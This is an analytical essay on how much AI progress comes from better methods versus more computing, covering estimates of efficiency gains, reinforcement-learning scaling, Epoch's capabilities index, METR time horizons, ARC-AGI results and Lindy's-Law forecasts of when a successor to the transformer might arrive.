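Part of the disagreement comes from measuring progress from different starting points. The transformer is the dominant source of progress since the LSTM, but it can't contribute to progress measured from the transformers of 2018 because it is already in that baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains 63 percent a year on LSTMs but nothing on ordinary transformers, over which they assume a constant twofold advantage. Anyone who joined the field after 2018 would mostly have seen small improvements.

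Small improvements may not have added up to much, however. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla, have raised training efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year. He bases this mainly on the MIT results and says he has no experience of training language models. His estimate leaves out techniques for processing long texts because he doesn't know how to quantify them.

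Genewein and colleagues have a stronger case if the small changes include data. The MIT team didn't test data, because prediction errors on different collections of text aren't comparable. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author avoided this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) by scoring models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They took one open model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and newer recipes 3.7. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 collection drew on a much larger part of the web, and its makers had trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

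In this experiment, too, the gains overlapped. Newer data and recipes together gave a gain of 1.57 times per year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would multiply to 44. The advantage of newer data may also shrink in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, but a large one can also learn from mediocre text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* claims that with enough computing it is best not to filter at all.

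The value of newer recipes, by contrast, may grow with scale. Patel and his co-author think these recipes mainly helped by making huge training runs possible, because networks become unstable or run out of memory as they grow. A change that prevents a crash at 10²⁵ operations has no effect on an experiment at 10¹⁹. Mixture of experts may be another example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found much larger gains than the twofold gain the MIT team assumed. One found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grew with computing. The estimates differ, but either would make mixture of experts a third large change, alongside the transformer and Chinchilla.

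Someone with a bigger budget could settle much of this by repeating the ablations at around 10²² operations, with data included and with all the changes reverted together as well as one by one. If the ordinary improvements together produced a gain in the hundreds, Genewein and colleagues would be right. "Many small changes" fairly describes what developers have worked on since 2018, but the experiments so far don't show that those changes account for most of the gain since 2012.

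### Why the yearly estimates disagree

Many forecasts use a single number for how much more efficient training becomes each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the main estimates, including several by its author, Anson Ho. He found central values from 3 to 20, with uncertainty ranges that together run from about 1.1 to 300. The table adds the results of the experiments and a guess published in 2025 by Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

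| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | About 1.3 | Learning algorithm since 2018, without the transformer and Chinchilla |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.57 | Open recipes and data, 2019–2025, small models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Frontier models, 2012–2023, extrapolated |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 (1.5 to 64) | Pretraining |
| Amodei, 2025 | About 4 | Methods and more efficient use of hardware |
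| Ho and others, 2025 | 6 (2 to 50) | Mostly pretraining, measured by benchmarks |
| Aaron Scher, 2025 | 16 (own guess 20, 2 to 200) | Mostly pretraining, at fixed levels of capability |

The lowest estimates come from studies that left something out or used small models, where the transformer has less of an advantage. The higher ones come from comparing released models, and they depend heavily on the method of comparison. One approach is to pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the computing needed to reach it falls. With few models to compare, this can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training computing, which implies a gain by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, per year.

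The other approach fits a statistical model to all the data at once, so its results depend on the model's assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. But companies with more computing probably also have better methods, and the researcher Parker Whitfill showed that this could make the true rate of progress from new methods as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own work.

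Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, can also inflate the estimates. Researchers usually count only the small model's training, so the computing that went into the large model appears as an improvement in method. Benchmark scores can also exaggerate progress if developers train for the tests.

Byrnes suspects double counting in Amodei's figure. If a company buys more chips, the difficulty of connecting them might reduce the share of their capacity it can use from 60 to 40 percent. If its engineers then restore it to 60 percent, the company may record a 1.5-fold gain from better methods. But it is only using its chips as well as it did before, so anyone who also counts the new chips has counted the same improvement twice.

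Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is that methods become 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Ten seems high for pretraining alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods would be about a million times more efficient. Ho finds that hard to believe, since the two models aren't so different.

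A more concrete comparison gives a lower figure. Andrej Karpathy's small open model nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold drop in cost into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the cost fell by a factor of 100, or about 1.9 times per year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the rate could be higher at the frontier.

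### What would remain on a fixed budget

The usual way to divide the credit is to multiply the yearly growth rates of computing and methods, then compare how many doublings each contributes. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If better methods add a factor of 3, effective computing grows 12-fold a year, and methods supply 44 percent of that growth. Their share falls to 25 percent with the small-model estimate of 1.57 and rises to 62 percent with Ho's estimate of 10. Either methods or computing could therefore be the larger cause, depending on which published estimate is used.

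This division assumes that methods would have improved just as much with a fixed amount of computing. Forethought tested this assumption using earlier figures from the MIT experiments. On those figures, the gain at the growing frontier was about 21,400-fold, but it would have been only 155-fold with computing held at 10¹⁸ operations. In doublings, that is about half as much progress, and nearly all of it came from the switch to transformers. The other half required developers to keep scaling up, but the same computing would have achieved much less without the transformer, so it makes little sense to credit that half to either cause alone.

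This result weakens the strongest version of the view that leading methods keep changing, because the largest measured gain since 2012 comes from an architecture that developers still use. It also doesn't support the view that computing is all that matters, since a poorer method such as the LSTM can waste much of the computing it is given. A replacement for the transformer could still look unimpressive at first. The transformer beat the LSTM by a factor of about 7 in a small experiment, and another method could start with a smaller advantage, or none, and still do better at large scale.

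### Reasoning models: better training or longer thinking?

The MIT analysis stops in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and maths benchmarks as they would have from ten times more pretraining computing. But these models also write far longer answers, so part of the gain comes from using more computing on each question.

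Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, has tried to separate the gains from new methods from the gains from more computing. He concludes that reinforcement learning made models somewhat better when the length of their answers was held fixed, but that most of the improvement came from letting them make good use of much longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one of his examples.

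His main evidence is two curves that OpenAI published for o1. On the AIME, a maths exam, a hundredfold increase in computing at run time raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in computing for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many orders of magnitude for the same improvement, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take a 10,000-fold increase. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 percent as training computing increased 10,000-fold across o1 and o3.

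Ord then compares this with the hundredfold steps in pretraining computing from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Other researchers estimate that matching one such step by longer thinking takes about 1,000 times as much computing, so matching it by reinforcement learning would take about 1,000,000 times as much. The last figure is very rough because it combines two rules of thumb and because OpenAI had removed the amounts of computing from the o1 curves.

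Increasing reinforcement learning was still good value at first because developers started with so little of it. In Ord's example, using ten times more raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, and the model then needs only a third as many tokens to do equally well. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. In October 2025 Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point, with perhaps one more cheap increase remaining.

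He gives a possible reason for the poor scaling in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, and once the model can guess most of the text, each new token still provides about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, that result carries

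H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, and falls to 0.47 bits when it succeeds one time in ten. A model that writes 10,000 tokens per attempt therefore gets at most 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that take a skilled person an hour or more, an attempt could run to a million tokens. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for each hour of computing.

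### How strong is Ord's case?

Ord acknowledges that bits are a questionable measure of what a model gains. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment contains many bits that hardly anyone needs, while the single bit recording whether a program works is almost always useful. His calculation also gives only an upper limit on what a model could learn, and developers can raise that limit by giving partial credit. Ord suspects that the main effect of the lack of information is that models improve less on tasks companies don't train them for. That would explain how reinforcement learning could work so well on maths and programming despite providing so few bits.

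Training and thinking time don't contribute separately, which is a harder problem for Ord's split between training and run time. A base model that writes 30 times as much doesn't do 30 times as much useful thinking, so reinforcement learning deserves some credit for making the extra tokens useful. SemiAnalysis gives it nearly all the credit for the improvement from o1 to GPT-5, but those models also differed in thinking time, so the claim doesn't refute Ord's split.

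Ord's pessimism about the future also depends on pretraining having stalled. Some readers objected that GPT-4.5, which he cites as a sign of the stall, scored about ten times higher than GPT-4 on a benchmark of programming tasks. Ord replied that this was only one benchmark and that earlier steps had felt much larger, even to people at OpenAI. He claims only that lower prediction error now brings less practical benefit, not that the scaling law for that error has failed.

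Finally, his slopes describe the training methods of 2024 and 2025, and better methods can change them. The most thorough public evidence is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), in which Devvrit Khatri and colleagues at Meta and several universities used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes. They found that a model's success rate R on new problems follows an S-shaped curve:

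R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the rate before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, ten times C_mid brings the model to 91 percent of its possible gain, and a hundred times brings it to 99 percent. The middle of such a curve looks like a straight line on the kind of axis OpenAI used, so Ord's factor of 10,000 may hold there but be too optimistic further up the curve.

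The team fitted the curve to the early part of a run and correctly predicted the rest, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Many popular adjustments, such as how to average the training signal over tokens, mostly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling. A few changed the ceiling, A. For example, calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised A from 0.52 to 0.61.

Compute-equivalent gain is not a useful measure in a case like this. No amount of computing would bring the less precise recipe to a success rate of 0.55, so the gain from a small engineering fix is infinite. For reinforcement learning, then, there is no single way to divide progress between methods and computing, even in principle. A developer can use more computing instead of a better method up to the less precise recipe's ceiling, but going higher takes a better method or a better starting model.

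The gains from reinforcement learning depend heavily on the starting model. In the same study, a larger model had a higher performance ceiling and overtook the smaller one with about a sixth of the reinforcement learning. Longer pretraining had a similar effect in the chess experiment. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably becomes more valuable with scale, as the transformer did, because a weak model rarely succeeds and so has little to learn from. It also says nobody has measured this properly. To do so, researchers would need to take a series of models with different amounts of pretraining, train each by reinforcement learning until it stops improving, and then test them all at the same answer length on tasks unlike those in training.

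## Whether capability trends hold when the method changes

Many forecasts extend a trend in AI capability and assume that it will continue even if developers change how they build the models. Scott Alexander defends that assumption in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He argues that new methods have mattered because they let scaling continue once an old method had stopped turning extra computing into better results. While language models keep improving with scale, he expects the leading companies not to pursue the alternatives. If the improvement ever stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try ideas they already have, followed by progress from the same point and at the same rate.

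If a capability trend holds when the method changes, a chart of it would show a straight line with at most a short pause, and the old method would have stalled before the new one took over. Reasoning models are the best available test because they have a clear starting date, 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Researchers have since scored models from before and after that date on the same scales. But this is only one change of method, so it can't show what usually happens.

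### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index links overlapping benchmarks because a single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. To link them, the index gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. A model's expected score is σ(a(C − D)), where σ is the S-shaped function also used in reward models and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

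The best score rose only 3.8 points in the fifteen months from March 2023 to June 2024, from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It rose another 12.7 points in the next six months. In September, o1-preview scored 135.8 and o1-mini 136.6, and in December o1 scored 142.7.

Epoch AI separates a one-time jump from a lasting change in the rate of progress by fitting one straight line to the record-setting models of each type, reasoning and non-reasoning. The non-reasoning line, which runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year, and the reasoning line rises by 14. In mid-September 2024, the non-reasoning line is at 132.7 and the reasoning line is at 137.3, so the change of method also brought an immediate gain of 4.6 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

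By these figures, Alexander is wrong about both the starting point and the rate. This barely weakens his broader conclusion, because people who extended the old trend would have underestimated progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each one to early data and checking how well it predicted the following six months. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the index, on METR's time horizon and on an index of maths benchmarks. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the exact shape of the trend remains uncertain. A forecaster in mid-2024 couldn't have used the two lines, because there were no reasoning models yet to fit the second one to.

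### When did the acceleration start?

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The index grew by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards. The 90 percent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which is also before o1-preview. If the date is right, reasoning models can't have started the acceleration.

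But that analysis required the two lines to meet, so it could not show a jump. If the true path jumps, the fitted line has to turn upwards before the jump to reach the new level in time. Epoch's later pair of lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024. The method would therefore produce a date around the spring of 2024 even if nothing had changed until September. In its discussion of the index's statistical method, Epoch AI acknowledges that it considered only a single breakpoint and that real accelerations may be more gradual.

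The non-reasoning models are better evidence of an early start. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus came out almost a year apart and differ by only 0.3 points. In the next year, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, non-reasoning models gained 11.1 points. Epoch's 6 points a year is the average of a nearly flat year and a year almost as fast as those of the reasoning models. Some of the later gain may have come from reasoning research, because developers can train an ordinary model on a reasoning model's output, as DeepSeek did for V3. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out before any reasoning model was public.

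The early slope also depends on its starting point. Epoch gets 6 points a year starting from GPT-4 and 8.3 starting from December 2021. In the longer series, Google's GLaM scores 109.0 that December and GPT-4 scores 125.8 fifteen months later, a rate of about 13 points a year. That is close to the recent pace, though the 90 percent interval for GLaM alone is 89 to 116.

The data could be read as one fast trend with a flat year after GPT-4, which would fit Alexander's view much better than two lines with different slopes. Epoch found that two connected lines explained the longer series better than one straight line in about 90 percent of resampled datasets by one criterion and 80 percent by a stricter one. But it didn't test a steady trend with a pause in the middle.

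Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, objects that the acceleration may be temporary, because companies are scaling up expensive new methods from a very low base. Ord's argument about the end of cheap increases in reinforcement learning also suggests this. The index doesn't yet show a slowdown. The frontier rose about 11 points a year from o1 to GPT-5, and about 15 points a year from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

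### METR's time horizon

METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success on a software task to the task's length. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. The trend looked steady in March 2025, when METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth since 2023 was within 11 percent of the rate for the whole period.

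Suppose a forecaster had known this in late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon METR now puts at 60 minutes. If the horizon doubles every d days, it should reach

H = 60 × 2^(t/d) minutes

after t days. With d = 207, which is close to seven months, and t = 346, H is 191 minutes, or about 3.2 hours, on 5 February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on that day, and METR measured its horizon at nearly 12 hours. On the forecaster's trend, 12 hours would have taken until March 2027.

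The two measurements are not strictly comparable, because the 60-minute figure dates from January 2026 and the 12-hour figure from after a correction in March. METR (2026) explains in *Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results* that fixing a mistake in the fitting procedure lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and earlier models' by less. The correction can't explain the forecast's error, because a lower starting value would have lowered the forecast too.

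A bigger problem is that METR had few tasks hard enough for Opus 4.6. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for the model runs from 5 to 66 hours, and that the apparent acceleration in the months before his article might be a statistical artefact. Even 5 hours is more than the forecaster expected, so the trend since early 2025 was probably faster than the old one, but it is unclear how much faster.

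The rate also depends on the starting year and the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for its original 170 tasks and for a revised set of 228.

| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the slope between them steeper. METR didn't retest models from before 2023, so the first row combines old and new values. The revised set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

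Some of the bend may come from the scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time adds equally to the difficulty for AI. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Frontier models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so part of the acceleration may reflect the tasks more than the models. This objection doesn't apply to the forecaster's example, because it begins at an hour.

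METR's time-horizon series doesn't show an obvious jump at the first reasoning models. On the original tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, o1-preview 22 minutes in September, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30 minutes in October, and o1 39 minutes in December. The October model did better than o1-preview even though it wasn't a reasoning model. The horizon had already roughly tripled between Claude 3 Opus in February and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The intervals for the four models released between June and December all overlap, so even their order is uncertain. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that because of such noise, the chart can show a trend over several years but not over shorter periods.

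METR's data are not reliable enough to show what happened to the trend after Opus 4.6. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### ARC-AGI-1

The puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 changed little between 2019 and 2024, so scores from those years can be compared without linking different tests. In 2020, GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles, while the winner of a public competition solved about 20 percent with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, that approach dominated for the next three years. The table adds the scores that the ARC Prize Foundation reported for language models at the time.

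| Date | System | Main method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Pretraining | 0% |
| 2020 | Competition winner | Program search | About 20% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Pretraining on a larger scale | 5% |
| 2024 | Best competition result | Test-time training | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | Preview of o3 | Reasoning | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | Preview of o3, 172 times the computing | Reasoning | 87.5% |

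Language models' scores rose 5 percentage points in the four years from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. At that rate, they would have needed over fifty more years to reach the o3 preview's lower score. Alexander's picture doesn't fit this case, because the old method had hardly worked on these puzzles and so never reached a point where the new one could take over.

The jump didn't come with the first reasoning model, however. That model, o1-preview, solved about 21 percent of a public set of puzzles, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on most of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The version of o3 it released in April 2025 solved 53 percent at its medium setting.

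Progress looks less abrupt when the competition results are included. Test-time training, in which a system briefly adjusts its weights to the examples in each puzzle, had already brought the best competition score above 50 percent in 2024. The competitions and the language-model tests used different hidden puzzles, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Even so, someone tracking the best system of any kind would have seen a large rise in 2024 before o3, while someone tracking only language models would have seen almost no improvement until scores jumped with o3.

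This may also explain why a composite index looks smoother than its parts. Models can score near zero on one benchmark for years and then improve suddenly, while improving gradually on others. If the sudden gains come at different times, averaging partly smooths them out. A new method can then greatly change results in one field but shift the index only slightly.

### Do the benchmarks favour the methods?

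People choose benchmarks with current models in mind. They drop tests that every model passes and rarely build an index from tests that every model fails. The essay *General capability* therefore calls benchmarks substantially endogenous to the models, meaning that the models being measured partly determine which benchmarks are used. It applies this point to the acceleration of 2024.

Reasoning models had a particular advantage on benchmarks. Testing hundreds of models cheaply requires tasks that a program can score, and so does training with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Maths and programming provide such tasks. Epoch AI acknowledges that the three measures on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in those two fields.

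The fourth measure in Epoch's comparison, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems and allows them only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Developers haven't concentrated on training for such conditions, so we would expect no acceleration on WeirdML if the faster progress were narrow. However, Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

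*AI in 2025*, the editorial of an annual review of AI safety research, reports a less favourable result from ADeLe, which rates models on separate cognitive abilities. Growth on ADeLe slowed after o1, from exponential or faster to possibly linear. As a low-confidence guess, the editorial attributes the apparent progress of 2025 in equal parts to real general improvement, test questions leaking into the training data, training aimed at benchmarks, and narrow reinforcement learning.

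An earlier change of method shows that the bias can also be in the opposite direction. In Epoch's extended data, OpenAI's InstructGPT scores 104.6 in January 2022, several points below GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, two models from the same winter that were only pretrained. The uncertainty is large, but the scores show no jump from training on preferences, even though OpenAI's raters clearly preferred the results. A forecaster who relied on the index would have missed a change that did much to make language models a popular product.

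In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a broader set of measurements that included longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap in performance, but METR has no comparable scores for older models on such tasks, so it is unclear whether the gap is widening.

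Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from the same month, looks at a trend outside benchmarks. He reports that the length of task AI could handle at an 80 percent success rate in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict. Four months at one company is a short record, and the work staff hand to AI may change as the models improve. Still, this kind of evidence could show whether the 2024 bend exists outside tasks with checkable answers.

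### Without reasoning models

Even where the trend continued, it may have continued only because someone found a new method in time. Extending Epoch's line for non-reasoning models gives one estimate of what would have happened without one. The line ends at 135.6 in February 2025 and would reach about 143.7 on 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The actual frontier had passed 143.7 by the end of March 2025, so on this estimate the field would have been about 14 months behind.

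That estimate includes the flat year after GPT-4. If non-reasoning models had instead kept gaining 11 points a year, as they did in the last year, they would have reached about 152 by June 2026. The actual frontier passed that level in November 2025, so the delay would be about seven months. The estimated delay therefore varies by a factor of two, depending on which part of these models' history is treated as typical.

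Comparing models built on the same base helps estimate the immediate effect of adding long reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, and R1, the reasoning model built on it, scores 139.7. The two versions of Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 released in July 2025 score 139.0 without long reasoning and 144.8 with it. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference is only about 1 point. These gains fit the jump of almost 5 points between Epoch's lines, but they are too small to explain a gap of 11 or 19 points in 2026. Most of that gap must come from faster progress after the jump.

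It is hard to know whether pretraining could have supplied that progress, because companies turned to reasoning before they had exhausted pretraining. *AI in 2025* argues that pretraining never hit a wall, and that companies chose post-training because very large models were too expensive to offer to users and post-training was about 30 times more efficient at the margin. Without that option, they would presumably have spent more on pretraining, and the extended lines would be too low. But the same shortage of suitable chips would have limited what they could do with bigger models, at least for a few years.

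This account also contradicts part of Alexander's claim. OpenAI developed o1 while non-reasoning models were still improving, so it didn't wait for the old method to fail. Companies can have good reason to change methods as soon as a new one offers more for the money, and capabilities may then improve faster without first stalling.

Another method might have filled the gap, as Alexander would expect. Researchers had known since 2022 that language models did better when they wrote out their steps, and test-time training was making progress on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview, though its speed doesn't prove that it would have found the method alone, because it already knew that reinforcement learning on chains of thought could work. Still, several groups were clearly close.

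A company could narrow these estimates by publishing scores for its latest base model before reasoning training. Base models have stayed weak on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1, so more pretraining would probably not have replaced reasoning training there. Most other tasks have no equally clear results.

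## How soon a new method could arrive, and what that does to forecasts

OpenAI had reasoning training ready while pretraining was still producing gains. Next time, the field may have to wait for a new method, and forecasters have to decide how long that wait could be. If today's method stops short of human-level AI, the error in a forecast that extends current trends depends on when the next method arrives. The forecast will be badly wrong if that takes thirty years, but may miss by very little if it takes three.

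### An estimate from age alone

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander estimates the wait from nothing but the age of the current method. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time tend to last a long time more. To see where his numbers come from, suppose we come across a method at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the method is t years old and has R years left, that share is t/(t + R), and R is greater than some number r whenever the share is smaller than t/(t + r). So the chance that the method lasts at least r more years is

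P(R > r) = t / (t + r)

This equals one half when r = t, so the median remaining life equals the method's current age. The chance that the method has ended reaches 25 percent when r is a third of t.

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a median of nine more years and a 25 percent chance of a successor within three. Deep learning was sixteen, which gives a median of sixteen more years and a 25 percent chance of a successor within a little over five. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs another invention of that size should give it a 25 percent chance of arriving within three to five years. That is about when people who think language models are enough expect AGI, so the need for a new paradigm is a poor reason to stop worrying.

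The table applies the same formula to other entries on his list of landmarks.

| What has to be replaced | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | About 70 years | 23 years | 70 years | 4% |
| Deep learning | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 16% |
| Transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 25% |
| RLHF | 4 years | 1.3 years | 4 years | 43% |
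| Reasoning training | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 60% |

The expected wait for a new method depends almost entirely on how fundamental the change must be. Someone who thinks AGI only needs a better training recipe than today's would expect to wait about two years, while someone who thinks deep learning itself must be replaced would expect to wait about 16.

Alexander explains when to use the rule in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten the same month. In his example, a visitor who knows nothing about geysers reads on a sign that one last erupted 100,000 years ago. It would be a strange coincidence if it erupted again within the hour, but not if it had last erupted ten minutes ago. He applies the same reasoning to the rise in AI capabilities. Counting seven years since 2019, he gets a 22 percent chance that the trend ends within two years. He recommends the rule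 only for "conditions of true ignorance" and prefers a real model of the process when one is available.

A forecast based only on a method's age is very uncertain. For the transformer, the formula gives a 90 percent interval of about six months to 171 years for its remaining life, and the average is infinite because the chance of a very long life shrinks so slowly. The predicted date also moves later as the method survives. If a successor arrives in 2035, exactly on the current median, a forecaster who applied the formula in 2034 would have given a median of 17 more years. That shift is reasonable when age is the only evidence, since each year without a successor suggests a longer-lived method, but it makes any other evidence valuable.

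The formula also assumes that everything eventually gets replaced. Alexander's essay on sigmoids gives the air speed record as a counterexample. Several generations of engine replaced one another until the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h, because nobody wanted to pay for the next generation. Investors are still willing to pay for AI's next generation, as LeCun's and Silver's companies show, but that could change if the current generation disappoints them.

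### Counting landmarks

We can also assume that landmarks arrive at random with a constant average rate, λ per year. The chance of at least one in the next r years is then 1 − e^(−λr). The gaps between Alexander's last four landmarks, from deep learning to chain of thought, are 7, 5 and 2 years, so λ is 3/14, or about 0.21. This gives a 47 percent chance of another landmark within three years.

His whole list starts in the 1950s and includes a gap of 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and modern deep learning. If we place the first entry in 1955, the list has five gaps in 69 years, and the chance of a new method within three years falls to about 20 percent.

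Three gaps are very little data. Even if the constant-rate assumption is right, a 95 percent interval for the first estimate runs from 12 to 79 percent. The list is also one person's selection, and it leaves out backpropagation, which researchers popularised in 1986 as a way to train networks with several layers, and the LSTM of 1997. Including those two raises the long-run estimate from 20 to 26 percent without adding any information about the future.

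A more serious problem is that the list mixes levels. The 7-year gap separates a learning principle from an architecture, the next gap separates that architecture from a training recipe, and the last ends with a way of using computing at run time. A rate based on all these gaps therefore covers landmarks of any kind. Since the recent ones are mostly shallow, the 47 percent is mainly the chance of another recipe or run-time method, which is not what LeCun or Sutton is waiting for. The 20 percent has a different fault, since much of it reflects decades when few people worked on neural networks and computers were too slow to make them useful. Lindy's formula avoids mixing levels if each calculation uses only one level, but each calculation is then based on a single age.

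Alexander also dates the methods inconsistently, the transformer by its invention and RLHF by its first successful product. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had described training on human preferences in 2017, the same year the transformer was invented. The next landmark may likewise already exist in a paper that hardly anyone has read.

### Is anyone looking?

Neither calculation accounts for how hard people search. Alexander thinks Lindy's Law gives an upper limit on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace. Later discoveries are usually harder, but in most fields a growing workforce offsets this and keeps the time between advances roughly constant. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence of this in computer chips, where keeping up the old rate of improvement now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

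But he also expects the leading companies to avoid alternatives while scaling still works. If they do, most of the new researchers are improving the current method, not looking for its successor, so their number is weak evidence of how soon a successor will arrive. How old the transformer is would matter less than when it stops improving. Genewein and colleagues agree that researchers would search harder if progress stalled. On this view, we should expect few serious attempts at a replacement while scaling works, and many soon after it stops.

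### From invention to full use

A new method also needs time to become useful. The transformer paper appeared in June 2017 and ChatGPT in November 2022, more than five years later. Adding that lag to Alexander's 25 percent date moves it from 2029 to 2034.

Alexander expects a much shorter lag next time. Developers spent most of those five years scaling up, and the computing capacity they built is still there. If someone invents a new method in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could soon train models the size of a human brain.

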